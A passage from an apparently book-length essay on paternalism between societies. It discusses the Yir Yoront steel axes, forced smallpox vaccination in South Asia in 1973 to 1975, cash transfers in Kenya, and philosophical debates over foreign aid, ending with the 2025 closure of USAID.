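The missionaries kept out guns, alcohol and harmful drugs, which was paternalistic towards anyone who wanted them, and brought in goods they thought would raise living standards. The short-handled steel axe was in greater demand than anything except perhaps tobacco. People could buy one at the mission, earn one by working, or get one at a Christmas party, where the missionaries gave them to whoever came, including women and children. Many of these axes then went into the bush as gifts or by trade.

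According to Sharp, the new axe did little for the Yir Yoront's standard of living. It lasted longer and did some jobs better, but they used it for little that they hadn't already done with stone axes, and they spent any time it saved sleeping. Kant's standard for a benefit is the recipient's own idea of happiness, and by that standard a woman who cuts tons of firewood in her lifetime has benefited if a better axe lets her sleep a little longer.

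The larger effects were on rank. Wives and sons now had axes that they called their own, while many older men, who distrusted whites and avoided the mission, had only stone ones. These older men had to ask to borrow steel axes from people who had always borrowed from them. Trading partners mattered less once a man could get an axe from the mission, and the gatherings where partners met became duller. Some men prostituted their wives to near strangers for axes and other goods. Sharp also thought that men had lost their self-reliance and come to depend on erratic missionaries, though they had always depended on distant strangers for the stone.

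At mission parties and on work gangs, whites gave orders to everybody at once, regardless of age or kinship. The Yir Yoront had no chiefs and were not used to this. If a white overseer put an Aboriginal man in charge of a gang digging post holes, the men who ranked below him worked while those above him slept.

Sharp described most of this as disorder, as it must have looked to the older men. He admitted that women and boys readily accepted their new freedom, but thought it also left them insecure. Anyone judging the missionaries has to decide how much the older men's loss should count, and a wife does not seem to have wronged her husband by owning an axe.

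A more reasonable criticism is that the missionaries do not seem to have realised that they were changing who depended on whom. Even if they had, no choice would have been neutral. Giving axes only to older men would have strengthened their hold over everyone else, just as working through village elders does in Wenar's account of aid. The casebook includes a checklist for field workers, with questions about who will benefit from a new tool, who is likely to suffer, and who took part in planning the change. The missionaries could have asked all these questions and still reasonably given axes to women.

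### The predicted collapse

Sharp considered the damage to belief the most serious. The Yir Yoront tried to fit European things into the clan system as new totems. Ghosts belonged to the Head-to-the-East Corpse clan, and because ghosts were white, people assigned whites and their goods to that clan too. But the steel axe was also an axe, which linked it to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan, and no myth yet explained which clan it belonged to. Sharp thought such puzzles would lead people to doubt the myths themselves. The steel axe, he wrote, was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He foresaw the destruction of Yir Yoront culture and possibly the extinction of the Yir Yoront.

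His study became a leading example for the view that transferring technology destroys cultures. *The Revolution of the Ax*, a 1959 essay, similarly describes a "chain reaction" when metal suddenly reaches a Stone Age society. The argument starts from the sound premise that tools, ranks and beliefs are linked, so a change in one spreads to the others. Edward Spicer, the casebook's editor, gives the example of the horse, which turned farming peoples of the North American Plains into mounted raiders within two generations. But those peoples took up a new way of life rather than simply losing their old one.

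Sharp's prediction that change would lead to collapse also assumed that a people's beliefs can change only a little before they break down. His 1937 doctoral thesis described the totemic system as "dangerously brittle". The anthropologist John Taylor, who later tested the prediction, quotes this phrase in *Of Acts and Axes* (Taylor, 1984).

Sharp's evidence for this came largely from further south, where Aboriginal people on cattle stations and the edges of towns had given up their totemic beliefs and, in his view, sunk into apathy. But white ranchers had also occupied their country, so the comparison cannot show whether imported goods or the loss of their land did the damage. Sharp knew he could not separate the effects of the axe from those of other changes, and he used the axe to stand for all of them. He also found that the population was shrinking both in the bush and at the mission,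 and he blamed the strain of contact rather than imported disease, which killed many people in so many other first contacts.

### Edward River after 1968

Sharp's warning was specific enough to check, unlike most warnings about fragile cultures. Taylor began fieldwork in 1968 at Edward River, a settlement that Anglicans had founded thirty years earlier, and worked there for much of the period up to 1975. He returned in 1988 and reported again in an article, *Goods and Gods*. Most of the 280 or so residents were Thaayorre and other neighbours of the Yir Yoront. Many of the Yir Yoront had moved to the older mission. Taylor's work is therefore more useful for testing Sharp's theory than for learning what happened to the Yir Yoront themselves, but Sharp had also studied the Thaayorre, and his theory applied equally to them.

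By 1967, when the Queensland government took over Edward River from the Church, the clergy had baptised some 270 people and married nearly half of the couples. This looked much like what Sharp had expected. But when Taylor arrived, church attendance had fallen steeply and the old beliefs survived. Adults and children could name their main totems without hesitation, and Taylor mapped sacred sites that he could link to maps Sharp had made in the 1930s. He also noticed that men still owned the axes and women had to borrow them. The steel axe's most famous effect had therefore either reversed or never gone as far as Sharp believed. This counts against his theory, and it may have been bad for the women too.

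Some customs had ended. The Yir Yoront had held their last initiation ceremony in 1946. They no longer performed rites to increase game and edible plants, since the store sold most of their food and they could hunt the rest with guns. The missionaries had forbidden the custom of exposing the dead on forked poles and had suppressed the violence that followed accusations of sorcery.

The residents had also invented new customs. They traditionally avoided places where someone had died, and in the mission's early years they abandoned the dead person's thatched house. They could not do this with the modern houses that the government built after a cyclone in 1964, so they devised the "house opening". Mourners stamp and bang on the walls, and dancers perform, some in a style taken from Torres Strait Islanders and others in dances from the old initiation ceremonies. Another family can then move in.

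The Yir Yoront also found a place for white people in their myths. In 1969 Taylor recorded a new beginning to an old clan myth, in which God tries to teach the ancestors to read and write. They find it too hard and hand back the books, the pencils and the guns, and God tells them to keep their spears and live on bush food.

In another myth, two brothers set fire to a large hut full of sleeping people. Those who escaped unburnt were white people, those with slight burns were Chinese or of mixed descent, and those with worse burns became the ancestors of other Aboriginal people and the Torres Strait Islanders. Taylor thought that someone had added this passage to an older story. Sharp had found nobody who could make up a myth to explain the steel axe, but a generation later these people had a myth that explained the origins of different races.

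### Why the beliefs survived

Taylor argued that Sharp had misunderstood the purpose of totems. Sharp had recorded more than 220 totems, ranging from clouds to shame, for a single clan of about forty people, and he took this clan to be typical. If it was, the 26 clans he studied would together have had about 5,000 totems, covering almost everything in the world, and a new object with no place among them would have been a real threat.

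Taylor never obtained a list nearly that long. He came to see totems as labels for mythical events at particular places, and those events gave a clan its claim to its land. On this view, a steel axe without a myth does not affect who owns which stretch of river, so it threatens nothing. But he did not collect a new list from the clan in Sharp's example, so he could not rule out that people had forgotten many of their totems.

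The residents also assumed that Europeans had myths, or "stories", for their own goods. When alcohol caused trouble, people said they did not have the story for it and did not know how to use it yet. In 1971 a friend from Edward River visited Taylor in Brisbane and suspected that the tall buildings were "from story". Taylor assured him that men had built them, but then drove him over the city's largest bridge, the Story Bridge, named after a prominent Queenslander, J. D. Story. When he heard the name, the visitor decided that the bridge must have grown up like a mangrove, and the rest of Brisbane did not puzzle him.

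In Taylor's view, the anxiety that Sharp saw in the 1930s was a temporary worry about how to get a regular supply of European goods, which people resolved by inviting the Anglicans to set up a mission. Sharp's own study contained some of the evidence against brittleness. The Yir Yoront had taken up steel axes before anyone settled which clan the axes belonged to, so they evidently did not need a myth before using a new tool.

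Sharp found the culture intricate and feared for it, but his fear led him to a conclusion close to the League of Nations' idea of tutelage. He expected the culture's collapse to give an understanding missionary the chance to introduce religion and help build "a new cultural universe". People who think that contact will destroy another way of life may want to take charge of it, as here, or to withhold useful things from it, as in the fictional bans on sharing technology. They are likely to overlook what its members can do for themselves.

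### The missions' record

Although the old beliefs had survived, by 1988 Edward River suffered from widespread alcohol abuse, rape, the neglect of children and old people, and fights that quite often ended in killings. Taylor wrote that tradition had no remedy for these problems. A lay preacher who lived there hoped that the Church could train leaders and give moral inspiration, but Taylor would not predict whether it could.

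He did not think Christianity there was merely superficial. Almost all parents had their infants baptised, a rite similar to the old custom of splashing newcomers with water from a local well, and Christian burial had become an accepted part of funerals. But only a handful of people went to church regularly, one of them an old man who believed the communion wine would lengthen his life, and no couple had married there for ten years.

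The missions also left the residents dependent on outsiders. At first the residents built houses and planted gardens with the missionary J. W. Chapman, and hunted when food ran short. As the Church sent more staff and supplies, they came to rely on rations and token wages. In 1966 the men earned on average slightly less than a quarter of Queensland's basic wage.

The government that took over in 1967 planned to turn Edward River into an ordinary country town that its residents could run. The residents took well to the new houses, cash wages and school. White managers were still in charge in 1975, however, because residents accepted orders from white staff but were unwilling to give one another more authority than kinship allowed. Sharp had seen the same difficulty among the post-hole diggers in the 1930s, and his predictions about authority proved more accurate than those about belief.

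## Smallpox eradication and forced vaccination in South Asia, 1973 to 1975

The smallpox vaccine was a much clearer benefit than steel axes were to the Yir Yoront, because it ended a disease that had killed hundreds of millions of people. It is the strongest example in favour of a duty to share knowledge with those who lack it. But in the last years of the eradication campaign, some vaccinators in India and Bangladesh broke into houses and vaccinated people who had refused.

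### What the vaccine achieved and what it cost

*40 Years without Smallpox* estimates that smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, while Small (2011), in *Smallpox*, puts the number at more than half a billion. Estimates vary because governments recorded so few cases. In 1967 they reported about 131,000 worldwide, when smallpox was probably infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing 2 million. In large cities almost every child caught it, and about 30 per cent of those children died.

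Many rich countries had eliminated smallpox through vaccination by the middle of the century. In 1958 the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, adopted a Soviet proposal to eradicate it everywhere (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020, *Re-assessing the Foundations*). Progress was slow until 1967, when the WHO began an intensified programme with more money.

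According to the WHO's official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), the intensified programme cost about $300 million up to 1979. Foreign contributions covered about a third of this, and the countries that still had smallpox paid the rest. If the programme is credited with preventing only one year's deaths at the mid-1960s rate, it cost about $150 for each life saved. Even if annual deaths had fallen by half without the campaign, smallpox would have killed more than 40 million people since 1980. The donors also gained, since they could stop vaccinating their own citizens. The United States had been spending about $150 million a year on protecting itself from smallpox, more than the programme's total foreign contributions.

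Smallpox eradication is as close as relations between societies come to Singer's pond. Wenar's objection that a child treated for worms soon has them again does not apply, because smallpox no longer exists. The vaccine killed roughly one in a million of those who received it for the first time, but smallpox killed far more. A rich country would have needed a very strong justification for keeping the vaccine to itself.

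India also had its own knowledge of smallpox. Marglin (1987), in *Smallpox in Two Systems of Knowledge*, describes variolation, in which inoculators scratched material from smallpox sores into the skin to cause a mild case, while reciting prayers to the smallpox goddess, Sitala. The British banned variolation in 1865, although some of their own physicians had reported that it worked, and the inoculators' skill disappeared. Marglin is right that this was a loss. But she notes that variolated people, unlike vaccinated people, were contagious, so variolation could protect those who received it but could not have ended the disease.

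### Search and containment

From 1962 India tried to vaccinate nearly everyone. Marglin cites a review of that effort which found that some vaccinators had copied names from the 1956 electoral rolls, and that registers in some districts listed people who had been dead for years as successfully vaccinated. William Foege, an American doctor, had meanwhile worked out another method in Nigeria, where he had too little vaccine for everybody. He looked for every case and vaccinated the people around it. In India the method worked like this:

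1. Search workers went to every village, usually one village per worker per day, and showed people a card with a picture of a child with smallpox. Anyone who reported a new case could earn a cash reward.
2. A team confirmed the case, traced where the patient had caught the disease and warned officials in places to which it might have spread.
3. The team isolated the patient at home and posted watchguards, who kept the patient in and unvaccinated visitors out. Officials were meant to feed the household and make up its lost wages.
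4. Vaccinators started with the household and the patient's other contacts, and then worked outwards through the neighbourhood.

This was possible because smallpox produced an obvious rash, had no silent carriers and did not live in animals. Vaccination within a few days of exposure also usually prevented the disease. Even so, more than 150,000 people took part in India, and each nationwide search used about eight tons of paper forms, according to the University of Michigan Library's *India Engages the Pandemic*.

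India reported 188,003 cases in 1974, 86 per cent of the world's total. It reported 1,436 in 1975 and none in 1976. In *Management of Smallpox Eradication in India*, Brilliant dates the last Indian patient's rash to 24 May 1975. Later that year Rahima Banu, a small child in Bangladesh, became the last person to catch the more dangerous form of smallpox naturally. The last natural case of any kind was that of Ali Maow Maalin, who caught the milder form in Somalia in October 1977. Independent experts certified eradication in December 1979, and the WHO's assembly declared it in May 1980.

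### Who used force, and how people resisted

In *Intimidation, coercion and resistance in the final stages* (1995), the historian Paul Greenough describes episodes between 1973 and 1975 in which American doctors working for the WHO bullied local health officials and coerced villagers. One of these doctors, Stanley Music, recalled that in Bangladesh his teams pulled women and children out from under beds, chased people who ran, and broke down the doors of those who locked themselves in. Another American, who worked in India, later called himself "awful in my conviction of purity of purpose".

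Nobody knows how often forced vaccination happened. The Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus*, which draws on Greenough's work, describes it as uncommon, but says official reports often dismissed resistance and under-reported coercion. Most of the evidence comes from the recollections of foreign staff, so Indian and Bangladeshi vaccinators may have used force in cases that left no record.

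The teams were under great pressure. The epidemic of 1974 was so large that many officials doubted they could end it, and one missed case could start a new outbreak elsewhere. After Nepal seemed to have stopped transmission, nearly 2,000 new cases appeared there, three-quarters of them from the neighbouring Indian states of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar. Supervisors also told teams to vaccinate everyone around a case, which left no room for refusals.

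People resisted by leaving their villages or by hiding under beds, in baskets and in large clay storage jars. Some thought the vaccine would kill them, and others did not want to anger the smallpox goddess Sitala. In California Healthline's *Bodies Remember What Was Done to Them*, the Indian doctor Chandrakant Pandav recalls that villagers in Bihar mostly asked him whether the vaccine was a new way to sterilise them. The question was sensible, because officials were already holding sterilisation camps and paying poor people to have the operation, although the government's worst sterilisation drives came only after June 1975. In Bangladesh, which suffered a famine in 1974, many people cared more about food.

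### Mohan Singh's argument

The best-known case comes from a 1978 article by Lawrence Brilliant, an American doctor on the WHO's team in India, and his wife Girija, which Marglin quotes. Mohan Singh, a leader of the Ho, an Indigenous people who live mainly in what was then southern Bihar, had repeatedly refused vaccination. One night a government vaccinator burst through his door while doctors and policemen waited outside. Singh chased the vaccinator with an axe until the others pinned Singh down and vaccinated him. He sucked out some of the vaccine and used a bamboo pole to attack the men holding his wife, Lakshmi, who bit one of the doctors hard on the hand. The team vaccinated the whole family.

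In the Brilliants' account, Singh then picked a cucumber from his garden and gave it to the doctor his wife had bitten. He said he believed that only God decides who falls ill, so his duty was to refuse the needle. He had done that duty, and it was no sin to be overpowered by so many strangers in the night. The visitors claimed to be doing their duty too. Now that it was over, they were guests in his house and he had to feed them.

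The people who used the force wrote this account, and its ending makes them look good. Singh gave them the cucumber while insisting that he had been right to resist, so the gift does not show that he had come to agree with them. His position resembles Las Casas's view that people must follow their own consciences even when they are mistaken. That view explains why Singh should resist, but it does not show that the vaccinators should have left him alone. He could leave his own health to God, but his refusal also affected his neighbours, who might not have wanted to do the same.

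### Protecting other people and protecting Singh

The team could have had two different reasons for vaccinating Singh by force. One is to stop him from infecting other people, and Mill's harm principle allows force for that purpose. The other, saving Singh himself from smallpox, is paternalistic.

Search and containment is justified mainly by the first reason, because it concentrates on the people most likely to pass on the disease. This justification does not depend on which society is more advanced, and rich countries had applied it to their own citizens. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on a Massachusetts man who refused smallpox vaccination during an outbreak, though a fine is much milder than a midnight raid.

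Singh's refusal endangered people who had not chosen the risk, including children, people whose vaccination had failed, and villagers whom the vaccinators had not yet reached. One might object that the vaccine protected those who took it, so his refusal mainly endangered others who had also refused and had accepted the risk, but this overlooks those groups. As long as smallpox survived anywhere, every other country also had to keep vaccinating its own people. An unvaccinated person living far from any case, however, posed little danger.

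The harm principle does not justify everything the teams did, though, because they often revaccinated people who were already immune. Marglin cites an observer who saw a vaccinator of about sixty chase an even older woman up a tree. At her age she had very probably already had smallpox or the vaccine, in which case vaccinating her would have protected nobody.

Some workers also gave the paternalistic reason. Music told Greenough that his teams regarded the villagers' fear as understandable but irrational and could not let people die needlessly. Soft paternalism might justify restraining someone who did not know what smallpox was, but people in Bihar knew the disease far better than most American doctors did. Singh had heard the vaccinators' case many times and answered it. He may have been wrong about what causes smallpox, but more evidence would probably not have changed his view of his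 duty. Only hard paternalism could justify vaccinating him for his own sake, and that would mean outsiders overruling his deepest beliefs on a matter he understood.

Singh could refuse the vaccine for himself, but a right to refuse it for a child who might die is much harder to accept. If smallpox was nearby, the case for vaccinating the children was strong even if they would never have infected anyone else.

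### Whether the campaign needed force

Force sometimes worked quickly. The National Library of Medicine's *Obstacles and Struggle* describes a religious leader in India whose opposition allowed smallpox to persist. After much debate, WHO staff vaccinated him by force, and his followers then accepted the vaccine. This account may be another version of Singh's story.

But persuasion also worked, often in the same region. Pandav sat on the ground with villagers in Bihar, sang folk songs with them and answered their questions. His team also adopted the local practice of hanging neem leaves outside infected houses to warn visitors away. When smallpox broke out among pilgrims at Pawapuri, a holy site in Bihar, officials won them over through their religious head (The India Forum, 2020). The French doctor Daniel Tarantola, who repeatedly vaccinated himself in front of villagers in Bangladesh, said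 on Radio Diaries that acceptance was usually very high when workers took the time to listen. Stanley Foster, who also worked in Bangladesh, told Marglin that "resistance totally disappeared when we hired local inoculators".

Marglin concludes that the resistance was basically political and only expressed in religious terms. Foster's remark fits that view, but it fits equally well if people trusted their neighbours more than strangers. Marglin also does not take Singh at his word, since he said he was obeying God.

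These are the memories of people who were proud of the campaign, and "totally" is probably an exaggeration. Persuasion also takes time, and vaccination after exposure works only within a few days. But the teams already posted watchguards at infected houses, so they could have confined a family that refused, and fed it and paid its lost wages until it was no longer a danger. Weeks of confinement are a serious restriction, but they would have protected others nearly as well without anyone holding Singh down. Confinement would have been harder if a whole village refused, because guarding hundreds of people takes many reliable guards. Force may have been defensible in a few cases like that, but routinely breaking down doors was not.

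Greenough thinks forced vaccination may have turned people against later vaccination campaigns, though this is hard to measure. India eliminated polio, with its last case in 2011, but only after vaccinators spent years overcoming rumours in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar that the drops caused infertility.

### More and less powerful people within India

Indians and foreigners ran the campaign together. M. I. D. Sharma directed India's programme, and the police outside Singh's house were Indian. *Struggling to a monumental triumph* (Bhattacharya, 2007) shows that the Indian authorities often disagreed among themselves. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru saw smallpox as a stigma on a modernising country, while many officials in the central and state health ministries opposed the effort or doubted that it could succeed. In the 1970s WHO staff sometimes approached Nehru's daughter, Indira Gandhi, then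 prime minister, who could press state chief ministers to cooperate.

The government of India had therefore accepted the help, but many of the people who received the vaccine had not. A doctor in Delhi was much closer in medical knowledge to one in Atlanta than to Mohan Singh. In a lecture recorded in the Weatherhead Center for International Affairs' *Bending the Arc at the Hinges of History* (2023), Larry Brilliant said that the campaign concentrated on Indigenous people, migrant workers, the lowest castes and poor Muslims in cities. He meant this as a preference for the poor, and it saved many of their lives, but it also meant that the people with the least power to refuse met the vaccinators most often.

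An elected government has a better claim than a foreign doctor to enforce public health rules, and Singh could at least vote against the government, which no subject of the East India Company could do. Bangladesh is more troubling, because a villager there with a complaint about the foreigners had nobody obvious to take it to. Music said in an interview for Global Health Chronicles that the foreigners had built "a whole parallel system" while the government's staff mostly "stood aside".

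*Smallpox and Its Eradication* reports that scattered African and Asian tribal peoples, most of whom could not read, had the most effective ways of isolating patients, so the campaign's doctors did not know more about everything. These peoples often put a sick person in a separate house, with a carer who had already survived the disease. Where people did this, the vaccinators had less reason to break down doors, because the villagers were already doing much of the containment themselves.

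## Foreign aid, cash transfers and the cuts of 2025

In the smallpox campaign, doctors decided what villagers needed and sometimes forced it on them. Most foreign aid involves no force, but donors usually choose the goods, the training or the clinic, and the recipients can only accept or decline. Recipients of an unconditional cash transfer can spend the money on anything. If outsiders often misjudge what a distant society needs, cash should avoid many of their mistakes. Sceptics have worried that people would waste the money or stop working, or that the extra spending would only raise prices for neighbours who received nothing.

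### Cash in rural Kenya

Between 2014 and 2017 GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households in Siaya County, in western Kenya. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studies the effects on the recipients and the local economy. Households qualified if their homes had thatched roofs, as about a third did. The money came in three payments over eight months through M-Pesa, a mobile-phone money service, and equalled three-quarters of an eligible household's annual spending. GiveDirectly told people in advance that no more would follow.

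The economists assigned the cash randomly in two stages. They divided 653 villages into groups of neighbours and randomly chose some groups in which two-thirds of the villages would receive cash and others in which one-third would. Then they randomly chose the villages within each group. This let them measure the effects on villages that received nothing but had many neighbours that did. In the villages that received cash, the payments at their peak exceeded 15 per cent of annual economic output, which could have raised prices sharply if local sellers had been unable to supply more.

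About a year and a half after the payments began, recipients were spending 13 per cent more than they would have without the programme. They bought more food, furniture and livestock, and the value of their homes rose by about 80 per cent. They worked as many hours as before. They reported no meaningful rise in spending on alcohol, tobacco and gambling, though few interviews took place soon enough after the payments to detect a brief increase.

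Households that received nothing also spent about 13 per cent more, mostly because they earned more in wages. Business revenue rose 65 per cent in villages that received cash and 48 per cent in the others. The researchers tracked the prices of 70 products in 61 markets every month and found average inflation of 0.1 per cent, and less than 1 per cent even in the months with the largest payments. They suggest that prices stayed stable because many shopkeepers and millers had been idle between customers and could serve more people at little extra cost.

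From these figures Egger and colleagues estimated a local multiplier of about 2.5, so each dollar given raised economic activity in the area by about $2.50 over the next 29 months. The money is spent more than once, as when a recipient buys maize, the seller spends part of the payment at the tailor's, and the tailor spends part of that. The multiplier is less certain than the effects on spending because the team had little data from the first months, when people probably spent the most. One of the economists, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chairs its board, which the paper discloses.

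The missionaries who gave steel axes to Yir Yoront women and boys changed who depended on whom. GiveDirectly let each household choose which member would receive the money. That avoids imposing the donor's view of family life, but it leaves the decision to whoever already has the most say at home.

### Fewer infant deaths

Several members of the same team later recorded more than 100,000 births in the area. In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) found that households that received cash around the time of a birth had about 19 fewer deaths before the age of one for every 1,000 births, a fall of 48 per cent. Deaths before the age of five fell by 45 per cent. The data come from families' memories, though people seldom forget the birth or death of a child.

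The benefit faded quickly when the money came more than three months before or after the birth. This helps rule out the possibility that healthier or more careful families chose to have children once they expected the cash. Gains were largest in households where the pregnancy began before anyone knew the household would be paid.

Women used the money in ways outsiders might not have planned. Hospital births rose by 45 per cent, and from three months before birth to three months after, women worked 24 fewer hours a week, a cut of about half. Infant survival improved most in households whose measured spending was likely to rise least, so a donor who judged the programme only by income would have missed its greatest benefit. Sharp had seen it as a drawback of the steel axe that the Yir Yoront spent the time it saved sleeping, but in Kenya rest probably helped to keep babies alive.

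GiveDirectly concedes that its cash programmes will always cost more per life saved than the health programmes with which it compares them. But Walker and colleagues calculate that cash given to women in the last three months of pregnancy would do about as well as several measures that the WHO recommends. Targeting cash in this way is not paternalistic, since the donor chooses who receives it but not how they use it.

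Two studies in Rwanda compared cash with programmes funded by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the American government's main aid agency. *Cash versus Kind* (2021) estimated that cash costing the same as a child nutrition programme would have cut families' debts by 73 per cent and raised their productive assets by 30 per cent. Neither the programme nor the same sum in cash improved children's growth within the year, but a much larger payment, of more than $500, did. In *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* (2020), cash grants to young people improved a broad range of economic and psychological outcomes, and combining the grants with a USAID job-readiness course brought no benefit beyond the sum of their separate effects.

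Given these comparisons, donors who offer training or goods instead of money should have some reason to think that these do more good than their price in cash. Vaccines often do, because they protect people other than the buyer, and a household in Bihar could not have ended smallpox with $1,000.

### Barnett on care and control

Most aid still comes in forms that donors choose. In *Paternalism beyond Borders*, the political scientist Michael Barnett describes humanitarian work as a mixture of care and control. Refugee agencies often decide what refugees need and which solutions are in their interest. After some disasters, survivors have asked for help burying their dead, but agencies have put shelter and clean water first. The UN refugee agency has adjusted food rations to push refugees to go home to dangerous places, arguing that returning later would be even more dangerous.

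Barnett counts all of this as paternalism, but the cases differ. Cutting people's food so that they will leave a camp meets Dworkin's definition, because it interferes with their choices for their own supposed good. An agency that provides water instead of burials may be tactless and may misjudge what matters to the survivors, but it leaves them free to bury their dead. In both cases the agency has power, since people with no other source of help can hardly bargain over its terms.

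In an earlier article, *International paternalism and humanitarian governance* (2012), Barnett argued that such paternalism had moved from strong to weak forms over a hundred years. In the later book he calls the present form "paternalism lite", because aid agencies now work in a world that values consent and self-determination. He does not condemn all of it, and notes that many practitioners defend overruling people when the alternative is death or severe deprivation. Most of them would probably defend the water supply, but fewer would defend the ration cuts.

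Unconditional cash removes much, but not all, of this control. In Siaya, GiveDirectly still chose thatched roofs as the sign of poverty and decided how much each household would get and when the payments would end, and recipients had no vote on these decisions.

### Rawls's duty of assistance

How much rich societies owe, and when they may stop helping, depends on why they owe it. Under Singer's principle, they must give until giving more would mean sacrificing something comparably important. The American philosopher John Rawls proposed a more limited duty in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought that well-ordered peoples, roughly those with just or at least decent institutions, must help "burdened societies", which lack the political traditions, skills or resources to become well-ordered.

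For Rawls, the duty is to help a society until it can manage its own affairs reasonably and secure its members' basic rights, including subsistence. The duty ends there, even if the society is still much poorer than those that helped it. He imagines two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life. Decades later the first is twice as wealthy, and Rawls thinks it would be unacceptable to tax it for the benefit of the second.

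The cut-off has an advantage for relations between unequal societies: it treats a people's way of life as its own responsibility and gives nobody a licence to keep improving it. But the example makes the principle easier to accept than real cases do, because both countries start out rich and choose freely. Even then, a child born in the pastoral country had no part in that choice. Siaya is a harder test, because about 40 of every 1,000 infants there died without the cash, many times the rate in rich countries. If Kenya's institutions count as decent, Rawls's duty might already have ended, while Singer's would not.

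The target also partly resembles the League of Nations' idea of tutelage, since the helpers must judge whether another society is well-ordered. But Rawls gives them no authority to govern in the meantime, and he warns them against paternalism. A helper who misjudges can waste money or stop too soon, but cannot refuse another people independence.

Rawls thought that a country's fortunes depend mainly on its political culture, and he doubted that money alone would change that culture. Thomas Pogge, a German philosopher who studied under Rawls, thinks this view understates the responsibility of rich countries.

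### Pogge and the duty to stop doing harm

In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Pogge argues that the rich, besides failing to help the poor, harm them by imposing international rules that foreseeably keep people in poverty when better rules are available. He aims to persuade even people who reject a duty to aid, since almost everyone accepts a duty not to harm.

Pogge's best examples concern dictators. Other governments recognise whoever controls a country as entitled to sell its oil and to borrow in its name. A general who seizes power can therefore sell the country's resources to pay the soldiers who keep him there, and his victims must later repay his loans. Rich countries get clear legal title to the oil they buy, and the prospect of such income encourages further coups. Pogge also criticises tariffs on poor countries' exports and the global extension of patents. Around 2000,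 a year's HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 at the patent holders' prices. In 2001 an Indian company, which Indian law allowed to copy the drugs, offered a year's supply for $350. In that case a more advanced society went beyond withholding its knowledge and pressed other countries to adopt laws that stopped them from using it.

The philosopher Mathias Risse objects that people in poor countries live far longer than their ancestors did two centuries ago, so the global order has on the whole benefited them. Pogge answers that the global order should be compared with a feasible alternative, not with the past. That seems correct, since slavery would still have harmed slaves even if their diets had improved.

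Alan Patten has raised a further objection to this answer. If rules harm people whenever other feasible rules would leave fewer of them poor, almost any failure to help counts as harm, and the argument no longer appeals to people who accept only a duty not to harm. Pogge's argument is stronger when he limits it to particular rules that rich governments demand and that harm poor people. Those rules do not explain all poverty, since neighbouring countries that face the same rules often fare very differently. But they do mean that part of what rich countries call generosity only offsets the damage done by their own trade policies.

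### Repair for colonial rule

Some people conclude from the history of colonialism that the former rulers should now leave other societies alone. Others, including the philosopher Daniel Butt, argue that past wrongs leave duties of repair. If they are right, former rulers have more reason than other countries to pay for aid, though perhaps less claim to run it themselves.

Reparations differ from aid in who should receive them and who controls them. Need does not settle who is owed reparations, so a wronged people could have a claim even if it were now fairly rich. A debtor also has no say over how a creditor spends the money, so if part of what Britain or France gives is repayment, the case for attaching conditions to that part is weak, which is one more argument for giving cash.

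The clearest claims come from living victims. In 2013 Britain agreed to pay about £20 million to more than 5,000 Kenyans whom colonial officials had abused during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s. Claims about older wrongs are harder to judge, since both the victims and those who harmed them may be long dead. Jeremy Waldron has also argued that changed circumstances can gradually weaken a historical claim, especially to land on which other people have since built their lives. Butt replies that states outlive their citizens, and that a state that fails to make amends goes on wronging the victims' heirs. States honour old debts and treaties, so it would be odd if their duty to make amends for old wrongs lapsed.

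In 2021 Germany acknowledged that its forces had committed genocide against the Herero and Nama in what is now Namibia between 1904 and 1908, and offered €1.1 billion over thirty years. It described the money as support for development and reconstruction and avoided the word "reparations", much as Australia had avoided admitting responsibility to Nauru. Many Herero and Nama leaders rejected the deal because the two governments had negotiated it without properly including them. They also objected that calling the payment aid let Germany present itself as a benefactor.

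### Easterly and Deaton

People who agree that the rich owe the poor a great deal may still doubt that official aid can deliver it. In *The White Man's Burden* (2006), William Easterly, a former World Bank economist, argued that aid agencies are run by "planners", who set grand goals and answer to the rich-country politicians who fund them. The poor cannot vote these agencies out or take their business elsewhere. "Searchers", such as shopkeepers and local reformers, find out what people want and lose their customers if they get it wrong. Easterly contrasts the nine million copies of a Harry Potter novel that reached readers in a single day with the failure to get twelve-cent medicines to dying children.

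This explains well why mistakes in aid go uncorrected, but it proves less about planning than Easterly suggests. Planners ran the smallpox campaign, and it worked, partly because anyone could see whether smallpox was still there. Searchers can also be wrong. Easterly praised a scheme in Malawi that sold bed nets to mothers, reasoning that people value what they pay for. The economists Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas then tested this in Kenyan clinics. Raising the price from nothing to 60 cents cut demand by 60 percentage points, and women who paid were no more likely to use their nets than women who got them free. Easterly's argument best supports honest measurement and some way for recipients to complain. Cash lets recipients choose what to buy in local shops, but they still cannot dismiss the charity.

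The economist Angus Deaton argues in *The Great Escape* (2013) that aid tends to damage the institutions that poor countries most need. A government that depends on taxes has to bargain with its citizens, who expect schools and clinics in return, but one that gets much of its budget from donors has less need of its citizens' consent and looks after the donors instead. Deaton would rather have rich countries fund research into the diseases of the poor, stop selling arms to bad governments and lower their trade barriers.

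South Korea and Botswana are exceptions to this pattern. Both relied on large amounts of aid in their early years and went on to build capable states. Donors can also bypass a bad government, though a parallel system of foreign-run clinics may weaken the ministry that ought to be running them. Deaton grants that health aid has saved many lives, but it is hard to weigh those lives against a slow loss of accountability that nobody can measure well. His argument is a reason to prefer some kinds of aid to others and to plan for aid to end, but it does not justify ending it overnight.

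### The closing of USAID

On 20 January 2025 President Trump's new administration suspended most existing foreign aid programmes. On 10 March it announced it would cancel 83 per cent of USAID's programmes, and it formally closed the agency that summer. The administration argued that the agency had misspent billions and had "little to show since the end of the Cold War", according to WBHM's *Study: 14 million lives could be lost due to Trump aid cuts*. The United States had been the largest donor in absolute terms, but its aid was 0.24 per cent of national income, which ranked it 25th among 30 donors.

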